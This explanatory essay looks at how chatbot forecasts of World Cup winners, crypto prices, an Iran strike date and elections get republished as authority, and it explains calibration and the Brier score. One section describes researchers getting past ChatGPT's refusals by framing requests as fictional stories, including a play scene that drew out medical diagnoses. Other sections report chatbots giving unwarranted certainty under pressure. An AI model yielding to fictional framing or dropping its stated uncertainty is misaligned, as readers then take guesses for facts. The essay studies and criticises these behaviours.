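# How AI assistants should answer requests for predictions that will be published as authority

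## What a forecast is, and how a chatbot's answer becomes a published claim

On 15 June 2026, four days into the men's football World Cup, the Indian broadcaster NDTV ran the headline "Four Different AI Chatbots Name The Same Team" on its website. *Who Will Win FIFA World Cup 2026?* (Paul, 2026) describes asking the same question of ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Copilot (Microsoft). All four picked Spain. Newsrooms run similar items about election winners and the price of bitcoin. Each centres on a republished forecast, which is a prediction made by a chatbot and presented by a news site, post or broadcast to readers who did not see the conversation.

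Such a forecast reaches its readers in five steps: a writer prompts the assistant, the assistant answers, the writer or an editor takes one name or figure from the answer, the outlet publishes it, and other outlets repeat it. Each step can add or remove information, and with each step fewer of the people involved know how the assistant produced the answer.

### From the prompt to the headline

Paul's prompt read "Who will win FIFA World Cup 2026? (maximum probability)". The words in brackets call for the most likely winner, and every tournament has one, even if its chance of winning is small. A prompt can also introduce things the assistant would not have assumed, such as a role to play, a shortlist of answers or a price the writer takes to be current. It can also rule out "nobody knows" as a reply. Daodu (2026), in *We Asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok AI Where XRP Ends 2026*, wanted the year-end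 price of XRP, a cryptocurrency, and told the three chatbots to "provide one number and your main reasons". At this stage, only the writer knows what the prompt was and how many attempts came before it. Paul and Daodu both published their prompts, and Daodu also reported when the chatbots were asked.

The answers Paul got contained more than a name. Copilot said there was "no single overwhelming favourite" and gave Spain a "16-17% chance", citing 16.1% from Opta, a sports-data company that simulates the tournament thousands of times. Claude called Spain the bookmakers' pick and added that there was "still enormous uncertainty ahead". Gemini put Spain "neck-and-neck with France". Such words and figures are the hedge, the part of an answer that tells a reader how uncertain it is. But the assistant may have read several web pages or none, and the writer can tell only from what the answer lists.

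The headline then leaves out the hedge. A team with a 16% chance fails to win about five times in six, but readers would not gather that from four chatbots naming the same team. NDTV printed the answers lower down, so a reader who scrolled could find the odds. The summary at the top of the article also gave them: "AI models gave Spain around a 16-17% chance". Of the four answers as Paul quoted them, however, only Copilot's contains a number, which it had taken from Opta and the betting markets. The summary presented one assistant's figure as the view of AI models in general.

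Publishing a chatbot's forecast adds the outlet's authority to it, and often a claim about the chatbot itself. *No es Argentina* (2026), in the Argentine daily La Nación, told readers that ChatGPT had "revealed" who would win. The British site JOE turned to ChatGPT "to eliminate all bias". *Chi vince i Mondiali 2026 secondo ChatGPT, Gemini e Perplexity*, on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, granted that a chatbot might do no better than a pundit but credited it with an analysis free of enthusiasm, nostalgia and football loyalty. Publication can also drop the forecast's date. All four answers Paul quoted include "right now", "currently" or "June 2026". The headline includes none of these, and it stays online after the odds have changed.

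The clearest example of news outlets repeating a chatbot forecast begins with Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity predict the 2026 World Cup winner* (2026), published two days before the first match. Elton Jones, who covers AI for the site, asked the three chatbots which team they thought would win and why. All chose Spain, with France second. Perplexity, an AI search service, ended its answer by calling Spain "my best guess, not a certainty", and Jones included that in his article. The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) then summarised the article in one sentence of a light piece about successors to Paul the Octopus, the animal that "picked" winners in 2010. GMA News' *AI replaces Paul the Octopus for 2026 FIFA World Cup tips* published that sentence in the Philippines: "with Spain predicted as the winners each time". SuperSport in South Africa and the Egyptian Gazette ran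 the same words. AFP's sentence left out both Jones's prompt and Perplexity's hedge. Jones had seen the conversation, AFP's reporter had Jones's account of it, and an editor in Manila or Cairo had only AFP's text. Readers there could not tell whether the three answers had expressed near-certainty or a slight preference.

Paul's result also spread quickly. CNN Indonesia published *4 AI Prediksi Juara Piala Dunia 2026, Semua Jagokan Tim yang Sama* (2026) the same evening. The headline means roughly that four AIs all backed the same team, and the article's keyword tags include NDTV.

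Retelling can even turn a description of a good outcome into a prediction. In February 2026, the American financial site 24/7 Wall St. collected forecasts of XRP's year-end price from Geoffrey Kendrick, an analyst at the bank Standard Chartered, and four chatbots. *5 Forecasters Called XRP's 2026 Price* (Thoelcke, 2026) graded them in November. Kendrick had predicted $8. Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had answered that XRP could reach $10 under ideal conditions. Perplexity had put the top at $9 if momentum held, and Claude had given $4 to $14 as its bull case, meaning the outcome if things went well. With XRP at $0.95, Thoelcke wrote that it stood below "every point target". Kendrick's $8 was a target, but these three chatbots had described how high the price might go in good conditions, which a forecaster can do while thinking those conditions unlikely.

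### Point forecasts, probability forecasts and calibration

A point forecast names one value, date or winner, such as "$1.40" or "Spain", and gives no probability. A probability forecast gives the chance of each outcome, such as "Spain 16%, some other team 84%". It can also give a range and the chance that the result will fall within it, such as "an 80% chance that XRP closes between $0.90 and $1.70".

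Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of forecasting systems built on language models, set out how the two are related. The forecaster has an information set I, which is everything available before the moment of answering, and a query, which fixes the target, the date and the rule for deciding the result. From these the forecaster works out a spread of probabilities over the possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no event the spread comes down to one number,

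P(Z = 1 | I),

the estimated chance that the event happens (Z = 1) given the information I. A point forecast is a summary of the spread, such as its middle. Many different spreads have the same middle, so nobody can work back from the summary to the uncertainty behind it.

In the three answers Daodu got on 5 November, when XRP was at $1.26, ChatGPT predicted a year-end price of $2.00, Grok $1.45 and Claude $1.40. Two weeks later the price was below a dollar. A reader can't tell from "$1.40" whether a fall of that size was unlikely under Claude's forecast, because the figure could be the middle of a narrow range or a very wide one. A range without a probability is not much better. ChatGPT's answer in February was $0.80 to $3.00, but 24/7 Wall St. reported no probability with it, so a reader can't tell whether the price had a 50% or a 90% chance of ending up inside that range. Outlets also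 turn probability forecasts into point forecasts. *How High Could Bitcoin Go in Its Next Bull Market* (Daodu, 2026) gave a subheading to one bitcoin peak, although ChatGPT had offered three with a probability for each.

A sensible probability usually starts from a base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. Forty-eight teams entered the 2026 World Cup and one had to win, so without any information about the teams, each has a 1 in 48 chance, or about 2%. Evidence about squads and recent form then raises or lowers that figure. Copilot gave Spain 16%, nearly eight times the base rate. That is a strong claim about Spain, but it still leaves an 84% chance that another team wins.

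A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match results, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Calibration alone is not enough, because someone who gave every team a 2% chance of winning at every 48-team tournament would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless as a forecaster. Xu and colleagues therefore ask for forecasts that are as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, where a sharp forecast concentrates its probability on few outcomes.

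### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score rewards both qualities in a single number. Take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the difference. The score is the average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever the result. A forecaster who says 70% about events that happen 70% of the time averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, somewhat better than always answering 50%.

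If an editor rounds those forecasts up to "will happen", they read as 100%. They then score 0 seven times in ten and 1 the other three, for an average of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Under the Brier score, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe, and statisticians call a score with this property proper. Brier scores should only be compared on the same set of questions. Giving each of 48 teams a 2% chance of winning scores about 0.02, but only because most teams lose.

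A forecaster's accuracy has to be judged over many forecasts, because a single result is weak evidence. An event with a true chance of 70% fails to happen three times in ten, so one failure does not show that a 70% forecast was wrong. Nor does one success show that it was right, since the event would also have happened if the forecaster had said 55% or 95%. Even ten results are few. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent events a 70% chance each has about a 15% chance of seeing five or fewer of them happen.

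Spain won the World Cup, beating Argentina 1–0 in extra time on 19 July, as PBS News' *PHOTOS* (2026) records. Scored as a yes-or-no question, Copilot's 16% gets (0.16 − 1)² = 0.71, much worse than answering 50%. NDTV's headline, if a reader took it to mean that Spain was certain to win, gets a perfect 0. If any other team had won, the two scores would have been 0.03 and 1. And if 16% was the true chance, then over many such tournaments the hedged forecast would average 0.13 and the certain one 0.84. So the single result makes the cruder claim look better than it should, and it cannot show whether the 16% ought to have been 10% or 25%. Thoelcke's verdict on XRP has the same weakness. ChatGPT's range "turned out to be the most accurate", but that range was wide, and the evidence was one price for one token.

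### Where a chatbot's forecast comes from

Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program its developer has trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The text stops at a cutoff date. Unless the model is given newer information, its answer about the World Cup can only reflect what people had written about the teams before then, so it can't account for a striker's injury last week.

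Most assistants can also search the web, and then a forecast may rest largely on other people's forecasts. Copilot's forecast relied on Opta and the betting markets. Since July 2026 ChatGPT has displayed World Cup match odds from Kalshi, a prediction market where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the contract prices serve as probabilities. Miranda (2026) reported this under the title *ChatGPT ya puede predecir quién ganará el Mundial* ("ChatGPT can now predict who will win the World Cup"), though the probabilities were the market's. Data can also go stale between the lookup and the article. Claude's forecast of $1.40 for XRP implied a rise of 8% from a price of about $1.30 the day before. By the time Daodu calculated the rise, the price had slipped and XRP needed to gain 11% to reach $1.40.

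Researchers at LMU Munich ran a public test of football predictions during the tournament. According to GMA News, they examined both the forecasts that models made from internal knowledge and the models' ability to use online information about injuries, squads and betting markets. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 picked Spain, while Mistral Large, a French company's model, picked France.

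Finally, a forecast depends partly on chance. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible continuation, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the text so far is "The most likely winner is", and the model gives "Spain" 60% and "France" 35%, then in ten fresh conversations about six answers will name Spain and three or four will name France. The model then goes on to write reasons for whichever team it has named. Chance can affect the answer at more points when an assistant also searches. Xu and colleagues treat each action, whether a search or the final answer, as a draw that depends on everything before it, so a different query early on can lead to different pages and a different forecast.

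The 60% in that example describes the model's choice of words, not Spain's chance of winning. It may also differ from the probability the model would state if asked for one. Each time a writer asks, they get one of several answers the model might give. If they ask five times and publish only the most striking answer, readers won't know about the other four.

Chance doesn't explain every change of answer. Jones asked the question again at the quarter-finals, for Tom's Guide's *The 2026 World Cup is now down to 8 teams*, and Punto Informatico covered the same three chatbots at about the same time. Punto Informatico reported that ChatGPT and Perplexity had switched from Spain to France, while Gemini had kept its pick. A month of matches had been played since the question was first asked, and the new prompt asked for an analysis of the eight remaining teams, so we can't tell how much of the switch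 was due to chance.

A chatbot's forecast can still be useful. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on standard questions by November 2026, and general chatbots were about six months behind. But the assistant controls only one of the five steps, its own answer, and often cannot know whether the person asking plans to publish it. The designers of these systems therefore face three questions: whether an assistant should answer such a request, how it should word an answer that strangers may read without the conversation, and how to test whether it handles both well.

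## How prompts force a single number or date

A forced-choice prompt demands a single answer and forbids uncertainty or leaves no room for it. Daodu's request for "one number" for XRP was a mild example. On 6 September 2026 Bitcoin.com News, a cryptocurrency news site, published 11 answers to a stricter prompt about the price of bitcoin at the end of the year. They ranged from $84,500 to $105,480. Bitcoin cost about $79,000 that week. *Current price of Bitcoin for October 8, 2026* (Hostetler, 2026) lists $79,299 for 8 September. All 11 answers therefore predicted a rise, of between 7% and 34%.

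### Four instructions in one prompt

The prompt quoted bitcoin prices and told the chatbots to answer as an analyst, in two to three sentences at most, with a "definitive closing price".

Analysts issue price targets for a living, so a chatbot playing one can't reply "nobody can know" without breaking the role. Its answer is role-played, meaning that both sides understand it is not the assistant's own sincere claim. A reader who sees only "ChatGPT predicts" doesn't know about the role. It is hard to tell how much the role changed the numbers, because all 11 answers came from the same prompt. The role was probably not the only cause of the optimism, since Daodu's XRP prompt assigned no role and its three answers were still 11%, 15% and 59% above that day's price.

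Quoting a price in the prompt guards against stale or mistaken market data, such as Grok's claim that XRP's record price was between $3.65 and $3.84, when the record is $3.65. But it also gives every chatbot the same starting point. If each then adds a moderate rally, their answers will be close together, and their agreement will be weak evidence of where the price will go.

The word "definitive" does more harm than the limit of two to three sentences. In September, December's closing price is not yet known, so an assistant that follows the instruction literally has to present a guess as settled. The length limit cuts the reasons short, but it leaves room for a range such as "an 80% chance of ending the year between $55,000 and $114,000", which takes up less than one sentence.

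Collecting many single-number answers doesn't recover the uncertainty that each one leaves out. Daodu's XRP article reported the median of its three predictions, $1.45, and the $0.60 gap between the highest and the lowest. That gap measures how much three chatbots' best guesses differ, though a reader might easily take it for a margin of error. If all three had named $1.45, there would have been no gap, but the price would have been just as hard to predict.

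### The range behind the number

A rough margin of error for the bitcoin answers takes a few lines of arithmetic. Traders describe how much a price moves by its volatility, which is the standard deviation of its percentage changes over a year. Suppose bitcoin's is 50%. That figure is an assumption, and someone doing this for money would use implied volatility instead, the figure that can be worked out from what traders pay for bitcoin options. Uncertainty grows with the square root of time, because daily rises and falls partly cancel out. On 6 September the year had 117 days left, counting that day, or 0.32 of a year. The standard deviation for the period was therefore

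0.50 × √0.32 ≈ 0.283.

On a bell curve, 80% of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle. Prices move in proportion to their level, so the curve applies to the logarithm of the price, and the ends of the range are

$79,000 × e^(±1.28 × 0.283).

Multiplying and dividing $79,000 by about 1.44 gives a range of roughly $55,000 to $114,000. With a volatility of 40%, the range would be about $59,000 to $106,000, and with 60%, about $51,000 to $122,000.

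All 11 answers fall in the upper half of the range. Under the 50% assumption, bitcoin had about a 41% chance of ending the year above the lowest answer, $84,500, and about a 15% chance of ending above the highest. The answers span about $21,000 and the range spans $59,000, so a reader who took the spread of the answers for the uncertainty would have thought the price nearly three times as predictable as it was. That reader would also have seen no sign that the price might fall.

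The calculation puts the middle of the range at the current price. Allowing for bitcoin's long-run rise would make little difference over four months. If bitcoin gains 20% a year on average, the middle moves up to about $84,000, which is still just below the lowest answer.

The price did pass that lowest answer for a time. It reached $86,489 on 4 October, according to Daodu (2026), in *Bitcoin Price Prediction for November 2026*, and was back at $78,050 on 1 November. By the morning of 2 December it had fallen to $59,818, according to Hostetler (2026), in *Current price of Bitcoin for December 2, 2026*. Late on 5 December it was $44,116, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin’s Dec. 6 Market Reading Shows $44,007.30 Quote and 4.12% Gain* (2026). Bitcoin.com News had also asked the question in May and asked it again on 27 September, and the price is now below every year-end figure from all three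 rounds. With 26 days left in the year, bitcoin would have to rise by 92% to reach even $84,500.

The 80% range hasn't held up either. Under its assumptions, a fall from $79,000 to $44,116 by 5 December had about a 1% chance. Such ranges normally miss one time in five, but the speed of this fall is a warning about the formula. Bitcoin lost 26% in under four days at the start of December. At 50% volatility, that is a move of six standard deviations, which is practically impossible under a bell curve. Real markets crash more often than a bell curve implies, so a sensible forecaster would have widened the range, especially at the bottom. The formula still gives a useful minimum for the uncertainty that anyone leaves out by naming a year-end bitcoin price in September.

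### A forecast with probabilities in it

Some of the forecasts in Daodu's series for 24/7 Wall St. can be scored because they include probabilities. *Where Could Bitcoin End October?* (Daodu, 2026) published ChatGPT's forecast on 23 October, when bitcoin cost $81,234. The forecast was around $80,000 on 31 October, with a "likely range" of $77,000 to $84,000. It also included a 25% chance of bitcoin ending the month above its opening price of $83,556, and a 30% chance of it falling below $78,000 at some point before the end of the month.

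Bitcoin lost 7.3% in October, as Daodu reported on 1 November, which puts the close near $77,500. The point forecast was about $2,500 too high, but closer than a guess of no change. The close was inside the likely range, near the bottom. The monthly gain did not happen, so the 25% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.06. The price did drop below $78,000, with a low of $76,141 on 30 October, so the 30% forecast gets 0.49. The average is 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to both. Two linked questions about one week are weak evidence of forecasting skill, but they can be scored.

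Whether 30% was a good estimate also depends on the exact question. With eight days left and a volatility of 50%, bitcoin had about a 29% chance of *ending* the month below $78,000. The chance of *touching* a price below that level at some point in those eight days was about twice as high, because a price that dips below a level is about as likely to finish above it as below. So 30% was a sensible estimate for the month-end price but too low for a dip, which is what the article's summary describes ("drops below $78,000 before month-end"). Either ChatGPT underestimated the risk, or a change in wording before publication changed the question.

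"Likely" is loose too, since by the same calculation the range of $77,000 to $84,000 had about a 44% chance of containing the result. ChatGPT also divided the influences on the price into flows in and out of bitcoin funds (40%), technology stocks (35%) and oil (25%). Numbers make an answer easier to check only when they refer to something observable. Nothing that happened by 31 October could have shown that the share for fund flows should have been 30%, even though these percentages look like measurements.

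Still, this answer was much better than any "definitive closing price", because it included a range and gave a fall the larger probability. It also shows that chatbots don't always predict a rise. Studies of stock-return forecasts are better evidence on whether they lean towards optimism in general, because they cover many more cases.

The series has since moved to dates so far ahead that readers are unlikely to remember to check the predictions. On 2 December, with bitcoin near $60,000, Daodu published ChatGPT's forecast of the next bull market, which put the peak in 2029. At an annual volatility of 50%, an 80% range for a price three years ahead runs from about a third of today's price to three times it.

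### Pressing for a date

A writer who doesn't get a single answer at first can keep asking. The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, did this in an article of 25 February 2026, which it described as an exercise on how AI models respond under pressure. The United States was building up forces near Iran, President Trump had given Tehran 10 to 15 days from 19 February to make a deal, and the two sides were to hold talks in Geneva on 26 February. The newspaper asked Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran", then pushed each to narrow its answer.

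| Chatbot | First answer | Later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | No date | Highest risk in early to mid-March; then 7 or 8 March |
| Gemini | A sequence of diplomatic triggers, no clear date | Between the evening of 4 March and the evening of 6 March |
| Grok | 28 February | 28 February again, with more caveats |
| ChatGPT | 1 March, with a danger window to 6 March | 3 March |

Claude's answers changed the most. It first answered that no one could know the day and that any specific date would be made up. When pressed again, it maintained this and added that even the decision-makers didn't know yet. It then gave probabilities, and rated a limited strike on nuclear and military sites followed by a pause for diplomacy most likely, at 40% to 45%. After one more prompt, it named the weekend of 7 and 8 March.

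The middle answer was the best of the three. Claude was right in its first answer that nobody outside the planning could know the date, but it could still make a forecast by spreading a probability over many possible days. The last answer replaced that spread with a single weekend. If the 45% covered the first half of March evenly, each day would get about 3% and that weekend about 6%, though Claude might have had reasons to give it somewhat more. If the first answer was sincere, the date was also an example of what Claude had warned about.

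Gemini later added that the strike would "almost certainly" begin at night, to make the most of stealth aircraft such as the B-2 bomber and to make incoming missiles harder to see. Details like these make a forecast more convincing, and an editor choosing which answer to quote will tend to prefer the vivid one. But they also make the forecast less likely to be right, because the strike would have to begin at night as well as fall between 4 and 6 March.

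The newspaper concluded that the harder it pushed, the more specific the answers became, although the situation itself had become no clearer. Claude's and Gemini's answers did become more specific, but ChatGPT only replaced one date with another. Grok gave one date both times and was less confident the second time, when it began by saying it couldn't predict the day with certainty.

Other things besides pressing also changed between the first answers and the later ones. Gemini and ChatGPT produced their later answers in "deep research" runs, in which the assistant spends much longer searching and reading. Grok's second answer came from a test version that reportedly ran four AI agents at once. An assistant that has read more has a good reason to revise its forecast, and ChatGPT's move to 3 March came with new material, including the departure of non-essential American embassy staff from Beirut.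 Only Claude's last change seems to have come from asking again alone, and that is one conversation. To separate the effects, someone would have to press the same model many times with no new information and compare the results with its answers when asked only the first question many times.

Still, a forecaster should change a forecast only when the evidence changes, and the user's wish for a date is not evidence about Iran. An assistant can honestly give the user a date by naming the most likely day and its probability, however small. When Claude moved from scenarios to a single weekend, it dropped the probability, so readers couldn't see how little weight to give that prediction.

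### Asking for a story instead

Three years earlier, Pham Hoang Van and Scott Cunningham, economists at Baylor University in Texas, had found a way around refusals without pressing the model. In April and May 2023, they worked with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. The training data for both stopped in September 2021, so the economists could ask about events of 2022 that they knew about and the models supposedly did not. *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) compared two ways of asking.

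The direct prompt asked for a prediction, such as the US inflation and unemployment rates for each month from September 2021 to June 2022. ChatGPT refused to give these figures. The other kind of prompt, which the economists called a future narrative, asked for a scene set after the events, in which someone who would know the facts recounts them. In one, Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, gives a speech in October 2022 about the past year's figures. The prompt included the instruction "Have chairman say each month one by one", and ChatGPT wrote the speech with the figures in it. A character looking back on settled facts has no reason to hedge, so the format suited the economists' aim of forcing ChatGPT to commit to a prediction.

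Two research assistants, using separate accounts, gave each prompt to each model 100 times in total, and the analysis covered the full spread of answers. With GPT-4, story prompts predicted the 2022 Academy Award winners far better than direct questions did. The stories named Will Smith as Best Actor every time and Jessica Chastain as Best Actress 42% of the time, though they missed Best Picture. Direct questions often did worse than random guessing.

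The economic results were weaker. On average, Powell's monthly inflation figures were closer to American consumers' expectations in the University of Michigan's survey than to actual inflation. The choice of speaker also affected accuracy, and an unnamed economics professor lecturing to students rarely got inflation right. When the prompt first mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Powell's inflation figures came out lower and less accurate, although the war pushed prices up and the information should have helped.

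Pham and Cunningham suggest that telling a story helps a model make better use of its training data. A simpler explanation is that where ChatGPT refused the direct question, the story prompt did better by producing any figure at all. The models may also have seen some text from after September 2021. To test for this, the economists repeated the experiment in May 2024 with models whose training data did cover 2022, and accuracy rose, in many cases to 100%. They take the lower scores of 2023 as a sign that the earlier models were predicting rather than recalling. But a model that had seen a little of the later news would also score below 100%, so the test makes a large leak unlikely without ruling out a small one.

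The economists suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT reluctant to predict because its terms of use restricted tailored financial and medical advice and help with gambling. They used a medical example to show how to get around this reluctance. ChatGPT-4 declined to say what a headache and blood in the urine might mean and recommended seeing a doctor. When they asked instead for a scene from a Tennessee Williams play in which a patient has the same symptoms, the doctor in the scene listed a urinary infection, kidney stones, a kidney infection and cancer.

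By 2026, users could get a price from a chatbot without setting up a fictional scene, and Daodu simply asked for one. But the analyst in the Bitcoin.com News prompt resembles the fictional Powell, since both have jobs that require them to state figures with confidence. The main difference is how the answers were used. Pham and Cunningham collected 100 speeches and could see how widely Powell's figures varied, whereas a news site that publishes only one answer given in character is presenting a line of dialogue as a forecast.

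### Picking out the hit

Israel and the United States struck Iran on Saturday 28 February, the date Grok had given. Within minutes, people online said Grok had predicted the strikes.

Across the four chatbots, though, a match was nearly certain. Grok had named 28 February, ChatGPT 1 March and then 3 March, Gemini 4 to 6 March, and Claude 7 or 8 March. Together they had named every day from 28 February to 8 March except 2 March, which fell inside ChatGPT's danger window. If the strikes had begun on 5 March, Gemini would have seemed to have predicted them, and if they had begun on 7 March, the credit would have gone to Claude, which had first declined to name a date. If the Geneva talks had produced a deal, hardly anyone would have gone back to the article to check that all four chatbots had been wrong.

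Grok deserves a little credit for the correct date. If the nine days were equally likely, a blind guess had an 11% chance of being right, so a correct date would be mild evidence of skill if readers had chosen the forecaster beforehand. They chose Grok because it was right, which weakens that evidence. Giving the same date twice adds little, since both runs could draw on the same public reports.

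The rest of Grok's answer matched events less closely. It had forecast a limited American strike if the Geneva talks failed, but the operation was a joint one with Israel. An Israeli defence official told Reuters that planners had chosen the launch date weeks in advance. If the official was right, they chose it before the talks on which Grok based its own date, though a deal might still have stopped the operation.

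Later accounts repeated the date but left out most of this. Republic World's *Did AI Really Predict the Date of a US–Israel Strike on Iran?* (2026) reported a post by Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, saying that it had "predicted the future accurately". The Indian outlet also quoted a sceptical post from X, Musk's social network, which said Grok had "processed thousands of geopolitical signals". Nothing in the original exercise supports that claim, so even the sceptic was crediting Grok with an analysis that nobody had seen. Çıtak (2026), in *xAI’s Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran*, on the technology site Dataconomy, included the condition about Geneva in the text, but the headline mentions only the success. The article's summary listed the other chatbots' dates as misses, which makes Grok look like the winner of a contest, although the same list could also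 have shown readers how much of the calendar the four chatbots had covered.

The Jerusalem Post corrected the story in a follow-up, explaining that Grok "guessed, and the guess matched". Grok had seen no classified plans, and a tense news cycle leaves only a few plausible dates, one of which a chatbot happened to name. The newspaper suggested that the claim spread so fast because Grok is closely linked to X, where people already share breaking news and screenshots. The original article had carried an editor's note that the newspaper was not predicting an attack on any date, but a screenshot of "February 28" leaves out both the note and the follow-up.

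The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a monitor of AI incidents for people who study AI risks. Its entry *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran* lists the exercise as a hazard, meaning that it had done no harm but plausibly could, by spreading misinformation or feeding escalation. The entry's AI-generated summary contains a different kind of error. It says "some models" initially refused to give a date, but according to the newspaper, only Claude refused.

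Anyone looking for a correct prediction can also find one among bitcoin forecasts. For *Bitcoin Price Prediction*, Daodu (2026) asked five chatbots in March 2026 whether bitcoin would reach $100,000 again that year. ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek (a Chinese model) and Gemini all projected a year-end price of at least that much, with targets of up to $250,000. Only Claude said no, and it gave a range of $75,000 to $95,000. On 1 November, with bitcoin at $78,050, an article could have reported that Claude was right. A month later the price was outside Claude's range too.

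In March, DeepSeek forecast that bitcoin would end the year at $100,000 or more, but warned that it could drop to $41,000 before recovering. By 5 December the price was within about $3,000 of $41,000, and someone could quote the warning word for word as if it had been DeepSeek's forecast.

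## Election and sports forecasts: many chatbots drawing on the same sources

In early June 2024, a month before the United Kingdom voted, two Sky News journalists asked ChatGPT, "Who won the UK general election 2024?" It replied that the election, "held on July 4", had resulted in "a significant victory for the Labour Party". According to Newsio's *ChatGPT tells users Labour has already won the election* (2024), a repost of Sky's report, the journalists asked several times, in different ways, and it named Labour the winner every time. Tech.co's *ChatGPT Shirks Election Questions After Inaccurate Answers* lists another premature result, a victory for Joe Biden over Donald Trump in that November's US presidential election.

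Labour did win, with 411 seats to the Conservatives' 121. Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July, and Trump won. Labour had led the polls by around 20 points for most of the previous year and a half, and the British press treated its victory as almost certain, while American polls were tight. ChatGPT probably repeated what people had written about each race. It then stated a prediction as a past event because the question "who won" assumes that someone has already won. Pham and Cunningham's fictional speeches similarly left no room for hedging.

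ChatGPT also gave seat counts, 467 for Labour and 101 for the Conservatives. A pollster's seat projection comes with the pollster's name, the date and usually a margin of error. ChatGPT's figures, as Newsio quotes them, came with none of these, so a user could not tell whose estimate they came from, if anyone's.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the answer "a bug", according to Inside Telecom's *OpenAI’s AI Now Dabbles in Politics*. ChatGPT then began to reply, "Sorry, I don't have information about the results of that election." That stopped the false reports, but users still didn't learn that the election hadn't happened yet or that the polls favoured Labour. In May 2024, the German outlet Correctiv found that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT-3.5 invented sources and gave inconsistent answers to political questions, according to Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions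 and fact-checks*.

### Ten chatbots read the same polls

Two weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, David Wheeler, who writes the newsletter American Muckrakers, asked ten chatbots which party would win the House of Representatives, which would win the Senate, and how many governors each party would have. He told them to read the polls, the betting markets and his own forecasting model first, then give one answer to each question with "no weaseling" (Wheeler 2026, *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*).

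All ten chatbots predicted that the Democrats would win both chambers. Wheeler was unimpressed because they had all read the same few websites: "You've got one opinion in ten costumes." He asked them again, this time telling them to ignore polls, markets and forecasters and to reason from the electoral map, history and the national mood.

| | With polls and markets | Without them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
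| House | 10 of 10 Democratic | 10 of 10 Democratic, at 68% to 92% | Democratic, about 255 of 435 seats |
| Senate | 10 of 10 Democratic | 6 Republican, at 55% to 65%; 4 Democratic | Democratic, at least 54 of 100 seats |
| Democratic governors | 24 to 27 | 24 to 27 | At least 28 of 50 |

The seat numbers come from Mesa (2026), *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. The number of governors comes from Scott (2026), *2026 Election Results*. Scott counted the governors on 6 November, when two races were still undecided.

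The House was easy to call without polls because the president's party had lost House seats in 18 of the last 20 midterms and the Republican majority was thin. The Senate map favored Republicans, since Democrats needed a net gain of four seats, mostly in states that lean Republican. Only the polls showed that the public mood might be bad enough for Republicans to lose those seats.

Counting winners exaggerates the change between the two rounds. Wheeler put the Democrats' chance of taking the Senate at 62% to 65% with the data. Without it, the six chatbots that switched sides still gave them 35% to 45%. That is a real shift, but a tally puts chatbots at 45% and 55% on opposite sides even though their forecasts are nearly the same. The first round's unanimous 10–0 tally hides how uncertain the forecast was, as do NDTV's four picks of Spain.

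Wheeler's instruction also didn't remove the data completely. Perplexity searches the web whatever the user says, and it had the live numbers when it predicted a Republican Senate. Meta's assistant reasoned from the 2024 map, and another chatbot predicted that Democrats would gain the governorship of Maine, which they already held. Wheeler reports only one answer per chatbot in each round, so chance may explain part of the split.

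Even so, the test is good evidence that the unanimous Senate forecast came from the polls, since the unanimity disappeared once the chatbots tried to do without them. The polls had the right winner, so on the Senate, a chatbot that passed them on served its users better than one that worked things out for itself. But a reader shouldn't count the ten chatbots as ten more forecasters in addition to the polls. Wheeler had even told them to consult his own model, so if he had been less candid, he could have presented their agreement as support for his forecast.

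### How much ten matching answers are worth

Statisticians have a formula for the value of forecasters who tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, so that their errors all have the same variance σ², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For m forecasters with unrelated errors it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

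m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If ten chatbots' errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.9, the chatbots are equivalent to m = 10/9.1, or about 1.1, independent forecasters. Asking more chatbots hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ. A hundred would be equivalent to 1.11 independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.5, ten would be equivalent to 1.8.

If a reader starts at even odds, one forecast that gives the Democrats a 63% chance of winning moves the odds to 63 to 37, or 1.7 to 1. If ten forecasters reached 63% from separate evidence, the reader should multiply ten factors of 1.7, which makes the Democrats about 99.5% likely to win. But if the evidence behind the forecasts follows a bell curve and correlates at 0.9, the ten forecasts count as only about 1.1 independent ones, and the chance is about 64%, one percentage point higher than after the first forecast.

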